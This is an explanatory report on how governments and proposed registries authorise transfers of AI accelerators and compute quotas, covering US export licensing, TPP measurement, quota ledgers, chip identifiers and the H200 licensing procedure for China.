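# Authorising transfers of AI chips and compute quotas

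## What is being transferred, and what does authorising it mean?

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved, such as Nvidia's H100. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most capable accelerators to China. By late 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), this requirement covered about 40 countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses these exports, was adding five more. Some researchers would go further and impose compute quotas, which would limit the accelerators that a state or company may hold or acquire, or the computation it may perform. Under licensing or quotas, somebody has to decide which transfers may go ahead. A transfer is any change in who owns or controls accelerators or quota, or in where accelerators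 are located.

Take a US cloud company that owns 10,000 H100s and wants to send them to a data-centre firm in Malaysia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which makes this consignment worth a little over $300 million. Malaysia is one of the five new countries, so since 19 November 2026 the shipment needs a licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That still leaves a good deal open:

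- Is the consent of the sender's government enough, or does Malaysia or some international body have a say?
- Must the Malaysian firm confirm that it wants the chips and accepts the conditions that come with them?
- If both sides live under quotas, whose quota do the chips count against while they are at sea?
- May the firm later resell 2,000 of them, or rent them by the hour to a customer in China?
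- A year on, how would anyone know that all 10,000 are still where the paperwork puts them?
- Could the chips themselves refuse to run after a move that nobody authorised?

The answers depend on what exactly the rules count, and on which events they treat as transfers.

### Why governments control the chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one party's copy takes nothing away from another's. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes them a good point of control. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can deny someone access to physical chips. Computing power is easy to measure and report.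 Finally, very few firms can make the chips.

AI chip production is extremely concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes both Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell generation on the same 4-nanometre process, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. IFP expected China's own output of AI chips to reach only 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. A regulator with access to a handful of companies can therefore see nearly every new accelerator when it is made.

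Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, roughly the size of the Malaysian consignment. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Counting chips also has limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing power, and that better algorithms and hardware weaken any control of this kind over time.

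US rules define which chips they cover mainly by performance. When BIS wrote the thresholds, it listed graphics processors and several kinds of specialised chip but left out general-purpose processors. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out that a general-purpose processor fast enough to cross the thresholds would still need a licence.

### Units

The US measure of chip performance is total processing performance, or TPP:

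TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step is two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (989 TFLOP/s). That figure already includes the doubling, so the TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. For several chips, the exporter adds up their TPPs, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the export regulations. Sixteen H100s have a total TPP of 253,184, and the 10,000 in the example have a total of 158,240,000.

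In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved certain exports to China to case-by-case review, and one condition was a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 per chip. Scher and colleagues count in H100-equivalents, which are calculated by dividing TPP by 15,824.

A quota counted in chips allows more computing power when a faster chip appears, whereas a quota counted in total processing performance (TPP) does not. Suppose two countries each have a quota that 10,000 H100s exactly fill, one counted in chips and the other in TPP. If Nvidia then releases a chip with three times the TPP, the first country's quota would cover 10,000 of the new chips and the second's only 3,333.

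| Quota | Filled with H100s (TPP 15,824 each) | Filled with the faster chip (TPP 47,472 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 158,240,000 TPP | 474,720,000 TPP |
| 158,240,000 TPP | 10,000 chips | 3,333 chips |

Under the chip quota, the country triples its computing power without breaking any limit. Computing power can also rise this way within a single chip generation. IFP rates the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy export rules. A chip quota has the advantage that an inspector can count chips by walking along the racks, whereas a TPP quota needs an agreed performance figure for every model.

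Agreeing on that figure can be difficult because a chip's TPP can depend on the number format used to calculate it. If a chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, its TPP is the same in both. But by IFP's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 50% higher when calculated from the 4-bit speed. IFP estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, chips produced in 2026 would give the United States 21 times as much computing power as China, based on Blackwell's 8-bit speed. Changing only the number format to 4-bit raised the estimate to 49 times.

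TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running finished models. Scher and colleagues therefore add a memory test to their draft treaty, which covers any group of chips that exceeds either the computing capacity or the combined memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s.

### Quotas on stock, flow and use

A quota can limit the chips a party holds at one time (a stock) or the chips it acquires in a year (a flow). The fullest worked examples of both are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS issued this rule in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

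That rule set a stock quota of 790,000,000 TPP of installed chips for each country in a large middle group, those that were neither close partners of the United States nor under a US arms embargo. The quota equalled about 49,900 H100s for the period from 2025 to 2027, and the Malaysian consignment would have used a fifth of it. Chips stopped counting once their owner lost, broke, relocated or resold them. Every stock quota needs some provision like this, but it gives an owner short of headroom (the part of a quota neither used nor reserved) a reason to report working chips as scrap.

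The flow quota belonged to an exception for small buyers. Each final owner could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (just short of 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. A flow quota covers only arrivals, so the records are simpler, but the total can grow without limit. A flow limit can also be a ratio. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* reports that the January 2026 rule for China caps shipments relative to US volumes. The permitted amount therefore rises and falls with American sales.

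Limits on use apply to the amount of computation performed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This is much of the reason their draft leaves groups of up to 16 unmonitored. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 chips in Malaysia would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours. A party can break a limit on use with chips that it holds lawfully and never moves, so enforcing the limit requires knowing what the chips are computing.

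Any fixed quota also permits more capable models every year, because training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year.

Most people who know of compute quotas know them from shared clusters, where an administrator limits how many accelerators, or how many hours on them, each user or project may use. Someone who needs more usually asks the administrator, sometimes through a project leader or an allocation committee. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam et al., 2026) describes such a platform for Finnish universities and companies, which allocates resources by role and has workflows for approving users. These quotas are easy to run because the operator controls the whole system, and every job goes through scheduling software that does not start jobs exceeding the limit. No one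 has that kind of control over the computing systems of two states, or even of two rival cloud companies.

### Kinds of transfer

In the simplest version of the example, the Malaysian firm buys the chips, and owner and location change together. Under US export law, shipping the chips on to Thailand would then be a re-export, while passing them to another user inside Malaysia, or putting them to a different end use there, would be an in-country transfer. Permission for one does not always extend to the other. For example, the exception for small buyers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* covered exports and re-exports but not in-country transfers, so a buyer could not rely on it to pass the chips to another user in the same country.

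A company may also move chips between its own sites, without a sale. The 2025 rule let approved data-centre companies from the United States and 18 close partners build in most of the world, but they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company could have exceeded these limits by moving chips from one of its own sites to another.

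Renting out chips changes neither their location nor their owner. The customer sends in work over a network and gets results back. BIS used to advise that this fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of November 2026 changed that for large volumes. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, the capacity of about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips already delivered can also come to need authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Malaysian firm could cross the 12,000,000 TPP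 threshold by signing one rental contract for 8% of its new machines.

The last kind of transfer involves no hardware. A company with unused quota for 10,000 chips sells the right to hold them, and only two entries change in the registry, the authoritative record of who holds which chips or how much quota. No country runs such a market for AI chips. The small-buyer exception had a loosely similar rule, which let an owner headquartered in a close partner country count chips against the annual limit of whichever other company was going to operate them.

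These events leave different traces. A sale abroad produces an invoice, a customs declaration and a physical shipment. A rental produces a contract and network traffic, and a sale of quota is recorded only in the registry. A scheme that defines "transfer" as shipment will miss rentals and quota sales, which are the hardest for an outsider to notice.

### Registration, notification and authorisation

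The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers registration, notification and authorisation in one article, which makes the differences easy to see.

Registration is the duty to keep a record of who holds what. Each state would submit a register of its larger groups of chips, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days. Registration alone does not prevent transfers. A consignment could leave the day after an update, and the register could then be wrong for up to three months. The register becomes useful when an inspector finds chips that are not on it or finds that listed chips are missing.

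Notification is a duty to tell someone about a particular transfer. The draft requires states to give 14 days' warning. Notice does not stop a shipment either, but it gives others time to send an observer or use whatever other powers they have. Notice after the transfer gives them less time. Under the November 2026 rule, US companies receiving chips in the five new countries need no licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Those reports can reveal a bad shipment only after it has happened.

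Authorisation means that a transfer may not proceed without permission. Under the draft treaty, the coalition's technical body must approve every transfer in advance, except in emergencies, when the parties may move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. Authorisation is the only one of the three duties that can stop a lawful operator's transfer before the chips move. It is also the slowest and most expensive to run, because someone has to decide every case.

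A rule requires authorisation if a shipment must wait for an official to act, and only notification if the shipment may leave when the official does nothing. This test is more reliable than a rule's official name. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security has a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which exporters notify the agency of certain shipments to China and other restricted destinations. But the agency reviews these notices, and in 2025 it wrote of getting more of them "approved during the initial review period".

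### What the controls are for

How strict any of this needs to be depends on the purpose. In export control, a government wants to keep chips away from particular users, so it cares who the Malaysian firm is, who owns it and who its customers are. An accurate count of the chips does not help if the wrong company is using them.

Under a treaty limit, states that distrust each other want proof that nobody holds or uses more than agreed. Chips missing from the record are a problem even if a friendly party has them, because the other side cannot tell them from chips that are being hidden. BIS planned to raise its quotas over time, with the allocation for one class of approved company growing eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 to stay about a year behind the largest training clusters. By contrast, Scher and colleagues expect that a treaty body might have to tighten its limits as algorithms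 improve.

In a capped market, holders may trade quota as long as the total stays fixed. The approver mainly checks that the seller has enough unused quota and that no unit is counted twice. The sale to Malaysia could satisfy an export licensing officer and still be refused in this market if the buyer's quota has room for only 6,000 chips.

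## What must a registry of chips and quotas record?

A registry must keep running totals of the chips each buyer already holds and those on the way, as well as a separate entry for every chip. An approver needs the totals to recognise, for example, that a buyer seeking 10,000 chips has room for only 6,000. If 2,000 chips disappear a year later, an investigator needs the separate entries to identify the missing ones.

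### Proposals, and what exists

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a directory that links each AI chip to its owner, so that states could check one another's training runs. Inspectors would pick chips from it at random and examine what those chips had computed. This would work only if the directory were complete, so a consortium of governments would monitor the factories and track the silicon through cutting and packaging to the final owner. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make suitable chips.

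Others took up the idea but disagreed about who should keep the records. One proposal would give the job to an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, instead recommended a national chip registry with random inspections in its comments to the US government (CNAS, 2024).

The research group Convergence Analysis proposed a US law that would direct BIS to register chips and collect reports of transfers. It expected registration to be fairly easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and only two or three vendors would need to cooperate. Collecting reports of transfers between two foreign companies would be much harder. The United States had no precedent for demanding such reports and would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export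 law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object, and it doubted that BIS could enforce the scheme without more money.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a registry as its first stage. At a minimum, the registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Member states would then add a chain of custody with random audits, later require security features in the chips, and finally withhold advanced chips from states that did not comply with international safeguards. The first stage could start quickly because it needs no new hardware. But the six companies do not include the Malaysian data-centre firm or any reseller it might deal with.

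No public evidence shows that a registry of this kind was operating by early December 2026. In June 2025, researchers were still urging BIS to require a simple notification for AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

The closest thing to a registry is in a pending US bill, the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would let the Secretary of Commerce record the location and current end-user of each exported AI chip and demand the necessary information from licence holders. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) extends that demand to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. Under both texts the Secretary "may" keep the record but does not have to. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves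 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the bill in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

BIS has its licence files and the monthly reports from US companies in the five newly covered countries. For H200 sales to China, it also receives lists of remote customers in countries of concern, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. These records describe particular transactions but do not provide a history of each chip.

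### A chip's life in the registry

The entries below roughly combine the proposals. The seven-day deadlines come from OHGOOD, and the others follow from each entry's purpose.

| Event | Who reports | What they record | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer or factory | Identifier, model, TPP, memory | On production |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Old and new owner, identifiers | Within 7 days |
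| Transit | Each holder in turn | Who has the chips, where they are going | Before departure |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Site, end-user | On arrival |
| Rental | Cloud provider | Customer, number of chips, start and end dates | Within 7 days of the start |
| Resale | New seller and buyer | As for a sale | Within 7 days |
| Loss or theft | Last holder | Identifiers, place, circumstances | On discovery |
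| Destruction | Owner | Identifiers, method, proof | On destruction |

A seven-day deadline is shorter than the 90-day update interval in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it is still too long for a quota if it runs from when the chips change hands, because the buyer could be over its limit for a week before the registry showed it. Where a transfer needs authorisation, the parties have to file the sale before the chips leave and confirm it afterwards.

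Rentals are the most frequent events to record, since customers can hire chips by the hour. OHGOOD proposes letting a customer authorise its cloud provider to write entries directly into the customer's registry account. If nobody knows when a rental will end, the provider would record it as open-ended and add the end date later. For small rentals, the provider would record only enough for an investigator to follow up.

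Some chips go to people who pose little risk, such as a hobbyist who renders video. OHGOOD would stop tracking these chips but keep a reference for each, such as the retailer's order number, in case one turns up in a large training cluster. A big AI developer that later buys one would have to put it back on the register. Auditors would check retailers whose sales took large numbers of chips off the register.

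Under both OHGOOD and Shavit's directory, a large loss could lead to an investigation. The Senate text would also require licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Reports of destruction should be rare, because owners who upgrade usually sell their old chips. Intelligence agencies are an exception, since security rules can require them to shred or melt anything containing memory. Somebody then has to read the identifiers before the chips are destroyed, because they may not be legible afterwards.

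### Identifiers

Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers. A number printed on a casing is easy to scrape off or copy, so OHGOOD calls for identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. One way to get all three is to store a secret key inside the chip. The registry sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the registry checks the signature against information the manufacturer filed. Separate security components that do this cost less than a dollar, while an AI chip retails for $40,000 or more. But the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because an owner could move a separate component to another board.

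Sastry and colleagues mention another option, a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. They consider it an open question how to add identifiers cheaply without damaging the chip. Shavit warns that even a good key can leak through side-channel attacks, in which someone recovers the key by measuring things like the chip's timing and can then fake the chip's records. Convergence Analysis thought hardware security features would be difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass, so it did not expect the US government to require them at first. OHGOOD would start with ordinary serial numbers and improve them later.

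Secretly making an unregistered chip is much harder than copying a registered chip's identifier. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult to build a secret factory for such "ghost chips" near the state of the art. A licensed factory could under-report its output, but monitors could install instruments on its machines or compare its purchases of materials with the number of chips it declared. An owner of registered chips could more easily report working ones as lost, or copy their identifiers onto other hardware for an inspector to find. A valid signature proves that the registry has reached something with the right key, but not who owns the chip.

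### Accounts and owners

A registry can track every chip and still be wrong about who controls it. OHGOOD would check a company's identity once, when the company opens an account, rather than at every sale. The company would also have to declare its beneficial owners, the people or organisations that ultimately control it, whatever name is on the account.

Quotas make it especially important to declare beneficial owners. If each company may hold 6,000 chips, an investor who sets up three companies with 6,000 each controls 18,000 chips, although every company is within its limit. The registry can apply the limit only if it adds up holdings by beneficial owner. It also needs a new declaration whenever control of a company changes, because selling a company transfers all its chips without a chip sale to report.

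### Two linked ledgers

Each H100 needs its own entry, but units of quota are interchangeable, like money in a bank account. A single ledger that tied particular units to particular chips would create needless work. Whenever a company sold some unused quota, the registry would have to check which units it was selling and perhaps reassign chips that had not moved. It is simpler to keep a chip ledger with one row per chip and a quota ledger with one row of totals per holder. Two formulas connect them:

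held = total TPP of the holder's registered chips ÷ 15,824

headroom = quota − held − reserved

A company with a quota of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents might hold 920,000 and have 50,000 reserved for pending arrivals, which leaves headroom of 30,000. Without the reservation, it would appear to have room for 80,000. It could then place two orders of 50,000 each, which would both look acceptable individually, and end up with 1,020,000.

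Now suppose that the following events happen in order:

| Event | Change in the chip ledger | Held | Reserved | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 920,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Sale of 40,000 H100s completed | 40,000 rows get a new owner | 880,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Theft of 5,000 H100s reported | 5,000 rows marked missing | 880,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| 4,000 faster chips destroyed | 4,000 rows closed | 868,000 | 50,000 | 82,000 |
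| 20,000 pending H100s arrive | 20,000 rows move to this holder | 888,000 | 30,000 | 82,000 |

Before the chips leave, the registry reserves 40,000 of the buyer's quota for them. It reduces the seller's total only when they arrive, so the chips count against both quotas while they are at sea. This ties up some quota for a few weeks, but the chips are always on somebody's account. If they vanish on the voyage, the seller still has to explain where they went.

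After the theft, the 5,000 stolen chips still count towards the company's total. They may still be running somewhere, and if the registry freed up that quota at once, any company could report a false theft, keep its 5,000 chips and buy 5,000 more. A treaty body would therefore have good reason to wait until investigators had found the chips or established that they no longer worked. Waiting is hard on an honest victim, and the 2025 US rule was more generous, since lost chips stopped counting against the country's quota.

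The destroyed chips each had three times the TPP of an H100, so scrapping 4,000 of them frees 12,000 H100-equivalents. When the pending chips arrive, 20,000 units go from reserved to held and the headroom stays the same.

The registry has to update both ledgers in a single step. If it reduced the seller's total before recording the buyer's reservation, the 40,000 chips would count against nobody's quota, and the buyer could use the same unused quota for another order. Regularly recalculating every "held" figure from the chip ledger would catch such errors and some attempts to alter the totals.

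### Incentives to report

OHGOOD proposes a refundable deposit to reward accurate reporting. A chip developer would pay about 5% of each chip's price when producing it, and whoever owned the chip later would get the money back, for example in five equal yearly payments. On the $312 million consignment to Malaysia, the deposit would be about $15.6 million, refunded at about $3.1 million a year. Owners would lose part of the deposit if random checks found errors in their entries. An unclaimed payment would alert the authorities that a chip might have been transferred without a report.

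The scheme needs the cooperation of only a few chip developers, which is easier to get than a treaty. The deposit would probably do more against careless bookkeeping than against deliberate diversion, because a smuggler who can charge more than 5% above the normal price profits even after losing all of it. Before the last payment, only 1% of the price is still at stake. The deposit also ties up capital, which is hardest on start-ups, as the proposal concedes.

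### One register or many

OHGOOD's register would be centralised. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global registry in its plan for a system that could halt dangerous training runs. Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, by contrast, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors check the declarations (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

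National registers are easier for governments to accept because the most sensitive data stay in the country, but a state can leave chips out of its register. Baker reports that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon in spite of it. Chips are made in a small number of factories, which allows an extra check. The entries in all the national registers, including lost and destroyed chips, should add up to the number produced. The registers would need common identifiers and a procedure for resolving mismatches, such as when the United States records 10,000 chips leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia records 9,000 arriving.

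Central control suits the quota ledger better than the chip ledger, because the quota ledger holds only a few totals per company or country and no addresses. Also, if two states kept separate quota ledgers, each could credit the same unit to itself. National chip ledgers that feed a shared quota ledger would be a workable compromise.

### Public or confidential

OHGOOD would make the register public by default, so that outsiders could study it and owners would find it harder to hide chips. It points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes the locations of power reactors.

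Publication would also help thieves, who could find valuable cargo by comparing register entries with public ship and aircraft tracking. OHGOOD suggests delaying publication or removing the most sensitive details. Hackers and spies are another risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the bill's security mechanisms to get location data from chips in sensitive US government and military systems. The House text does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, but this only partly answers the objection, because the same chip models are sold at home and abroad. A registry that relied on owners' reports would avoid this weakness, but its database would still be worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports of computing use could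 also be stolen, and that staff who leave the regulator for a competitor could take secrets with them.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar or worse exposure before. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The weapon bases are the closer comparison for a sensitive data centre, and each country disclosed them to a treaty partner. This supports giving inspectors and other governments the details while publishing only national totals.

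A country that saw from those totals how far behind it was might rush to catch up. Secrecy has risks too. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure for a larger American programme.

They also ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a chip registry, and whether the registry would intrude on private individuals. They note that governments already track many private activities. For example, US businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. Their main safeguard is to track only kinds or quantities of chips that few individuals own.

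### The minimum size to track

Proposals differ widely on how large a group of chips must be before a registry records it. Scher and colleagues would cover any group with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended a US registry of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). That threshold came from an earlier executive order. The institute noted that such a cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 11 days, and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate, since the same run would then take about a quarter of a year.

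The 10,000 H100s in Malaysia would fall 1% short of even the lower threshold if measured by their 16-bit speed, but would easily pass it if measured by their 8-bit speed.

A high minimum keeps small users out of the registry and costs little to run. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so even a fairly low minimum would leave almost all computing outside the registry. But owners can stay below a high minimum by splitting their holdings. The Future of Life Institute's definition covers machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them, so a company could put half its chips in a second building and have two clusters below the threshold. Such splitting may be acceptable if the aim is to find sites that can handle the largest training runs. A quota on total holdings, however, needs a minimum that applies to all the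 chips a beneficial owner controls, wherever they are.

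## Who approves transfers of AI chips today?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually decides whether to approve a transfer of AI chips, even when neither the sender nor the receiver is American. The Foreign Direct Product Rule brings Nvidia's processors under US export law even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it repealed most of its 2025 framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China and Malaysia have their own approval processes. No international body approves transfers, and the three countries have no joint procedure, so a consignment can have one government's permission and wait months for another's.

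### Where a US licence is needed

US export law sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise other security concerns, such as missile programmes. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these countries, unless the country also belongs to one of two trusted groups, A:5 and A:6. They also need one to sell the chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to an unauthorised user, place or use. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting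 the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

Many of these applications should succeed. BIS often starts from a presumption, an outcome it must reach unless there is a stated reason to decide otherwise. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes approval for D:1 and D:4 countries and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and denial for most transactions involving Macau or the D:5 countries. BIS reviews certain less powerful chips for China case by case, with no presumption.

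Whether the 10,000 H100s going to Malaysia need a licence depends on who owns the receiving company. If it is a Malaysian data-centre firm, its supplier needs a licence, and BIS would normally want the firm to sign a statement (form BIS-711) saying what it will do with the chips. The American cloud company could send the same chips to its own Malaysian subsidiary without a licence and report monthly.

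BIS also controls an earlier transfer, when a factory hands over finished chips. According to Holland & Knight, a factory or packaging company needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, wherever they are going, unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Designers with headquarters in Israel, among other countries, cannot qualify as authorised, so they need BIS's individual approval. This control applies to far fewer companies than a control on buyers, but BIS cannot use it to track where a chip goes after its first sale.

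Exporters apply to BIS for licences, but BIS does not always make the policy. It described its November rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the US government was split on whether to issue the rule.

### One licence, from application to delivery

The best-documented procedure is the one for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Until the end of 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed licence applications for these sales with a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The following month, BIS moved to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Besides meeting the TPP limit of 21,000, a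 chip must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot use the rule to sell a new chip designed for China.

Suppose that Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. Nvidia is the applicant, and the Chinese company does not file anything with BIS itself. Nvidia sends the application through BIS's online system, along with a certification and supporting evidence on these points:

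- **US sales.** Nvidia states how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States and gives the chip's performance figures, with an explanation of any changes since launch.
- **US supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order for Nvidia's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of the H200 to China and Macau must stay within a limit tied to American sales.
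- **Users.** No military, intelligence or weapons user may receive the chips or reach them over a network.
- **The buyer's precautions.** Nvidia describes how the buyer screens its customers and guards its building, and lists any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

BIS estimates that an ordinary application takes 29.7 minutes to submit. That can hardly include finding out who a Chinese cloud company's customers are.

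Much of this evidence can only come from the buyer, so in practice the buyer must consent, even though it is not a party to the application. If the buyer rents out computing power, Nvidia must also verify some promises about the buyer's future conduct. One is that, unless BIS agrees, neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download. The regulation allows BIS to confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but does not explain how officials would find out about a breach inside a Chinese data centre.

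BIS then decides with other agencies. Under Executive Order 12981, which has governed export licensing since 1995, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a department that still objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually the President. The order allows 90 days for the whole process. Neither the order nor the January rule gives China's government a vote.

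After approval, an independent laboratory must confirm that every shipment matches the application before the chips can leave. It may test a sample that it selects from the batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another.

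Because of the testing requirement, the chips must go from Taiwan to the United States before going to China. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. Eligible chips that enter the country on this route are subject to a 25% tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The route therefore lets the US government inspect the chips and collect a share of the sale through the tariff.

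Once the chips are in China, a resale needs a new decision. If the buyer wanted to sell 2,000 of its H200s to another Chinese company, BIS would treat the sale as an in-country transfer and presume denial. It would also presume denial for re-exports to China from a third country, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes. The second company might well get permission to buy 2,000 new H200s from Nvidia, with fresh screening and testing, but it would probably be refused identical chips from the first buyer. The stricter rule for resale makes sense if BIS worries most about losing track of chips, since the American exporter has no part in a resale.

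The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia. This may have changed in November. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the new rule, case-by-case review also covers less powerful chips for companies headquartered in China or Macau.

### The volume limit on H200s

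The rule limits exports to China and Macau to 50% of the total processing performance shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts each model separately, from the date it first shipped commercially in the United States to the date of the application:

maximum exports to China and Macau = 0.5 × US shipments of the same model

If the chips are all H200s, counting them gives the same answer as adding up their TPP. Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers and 395,000 to China. The limit is 400,000, so Nvidia can ship only 5,000 more to China and cannot fill the order for 10,000 until American shipments reach 810,000.

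Because the rule counts shipments since launch, the limit never falls, and chips that break or become obsolete in China still count toward it. The rule would be of little use to an approver who wanted to keep China's computing power below a fixed level. It does keep Nvidia from selling more H200s to China than to the United States, which fits BIS's stated aim of protecting American supply.

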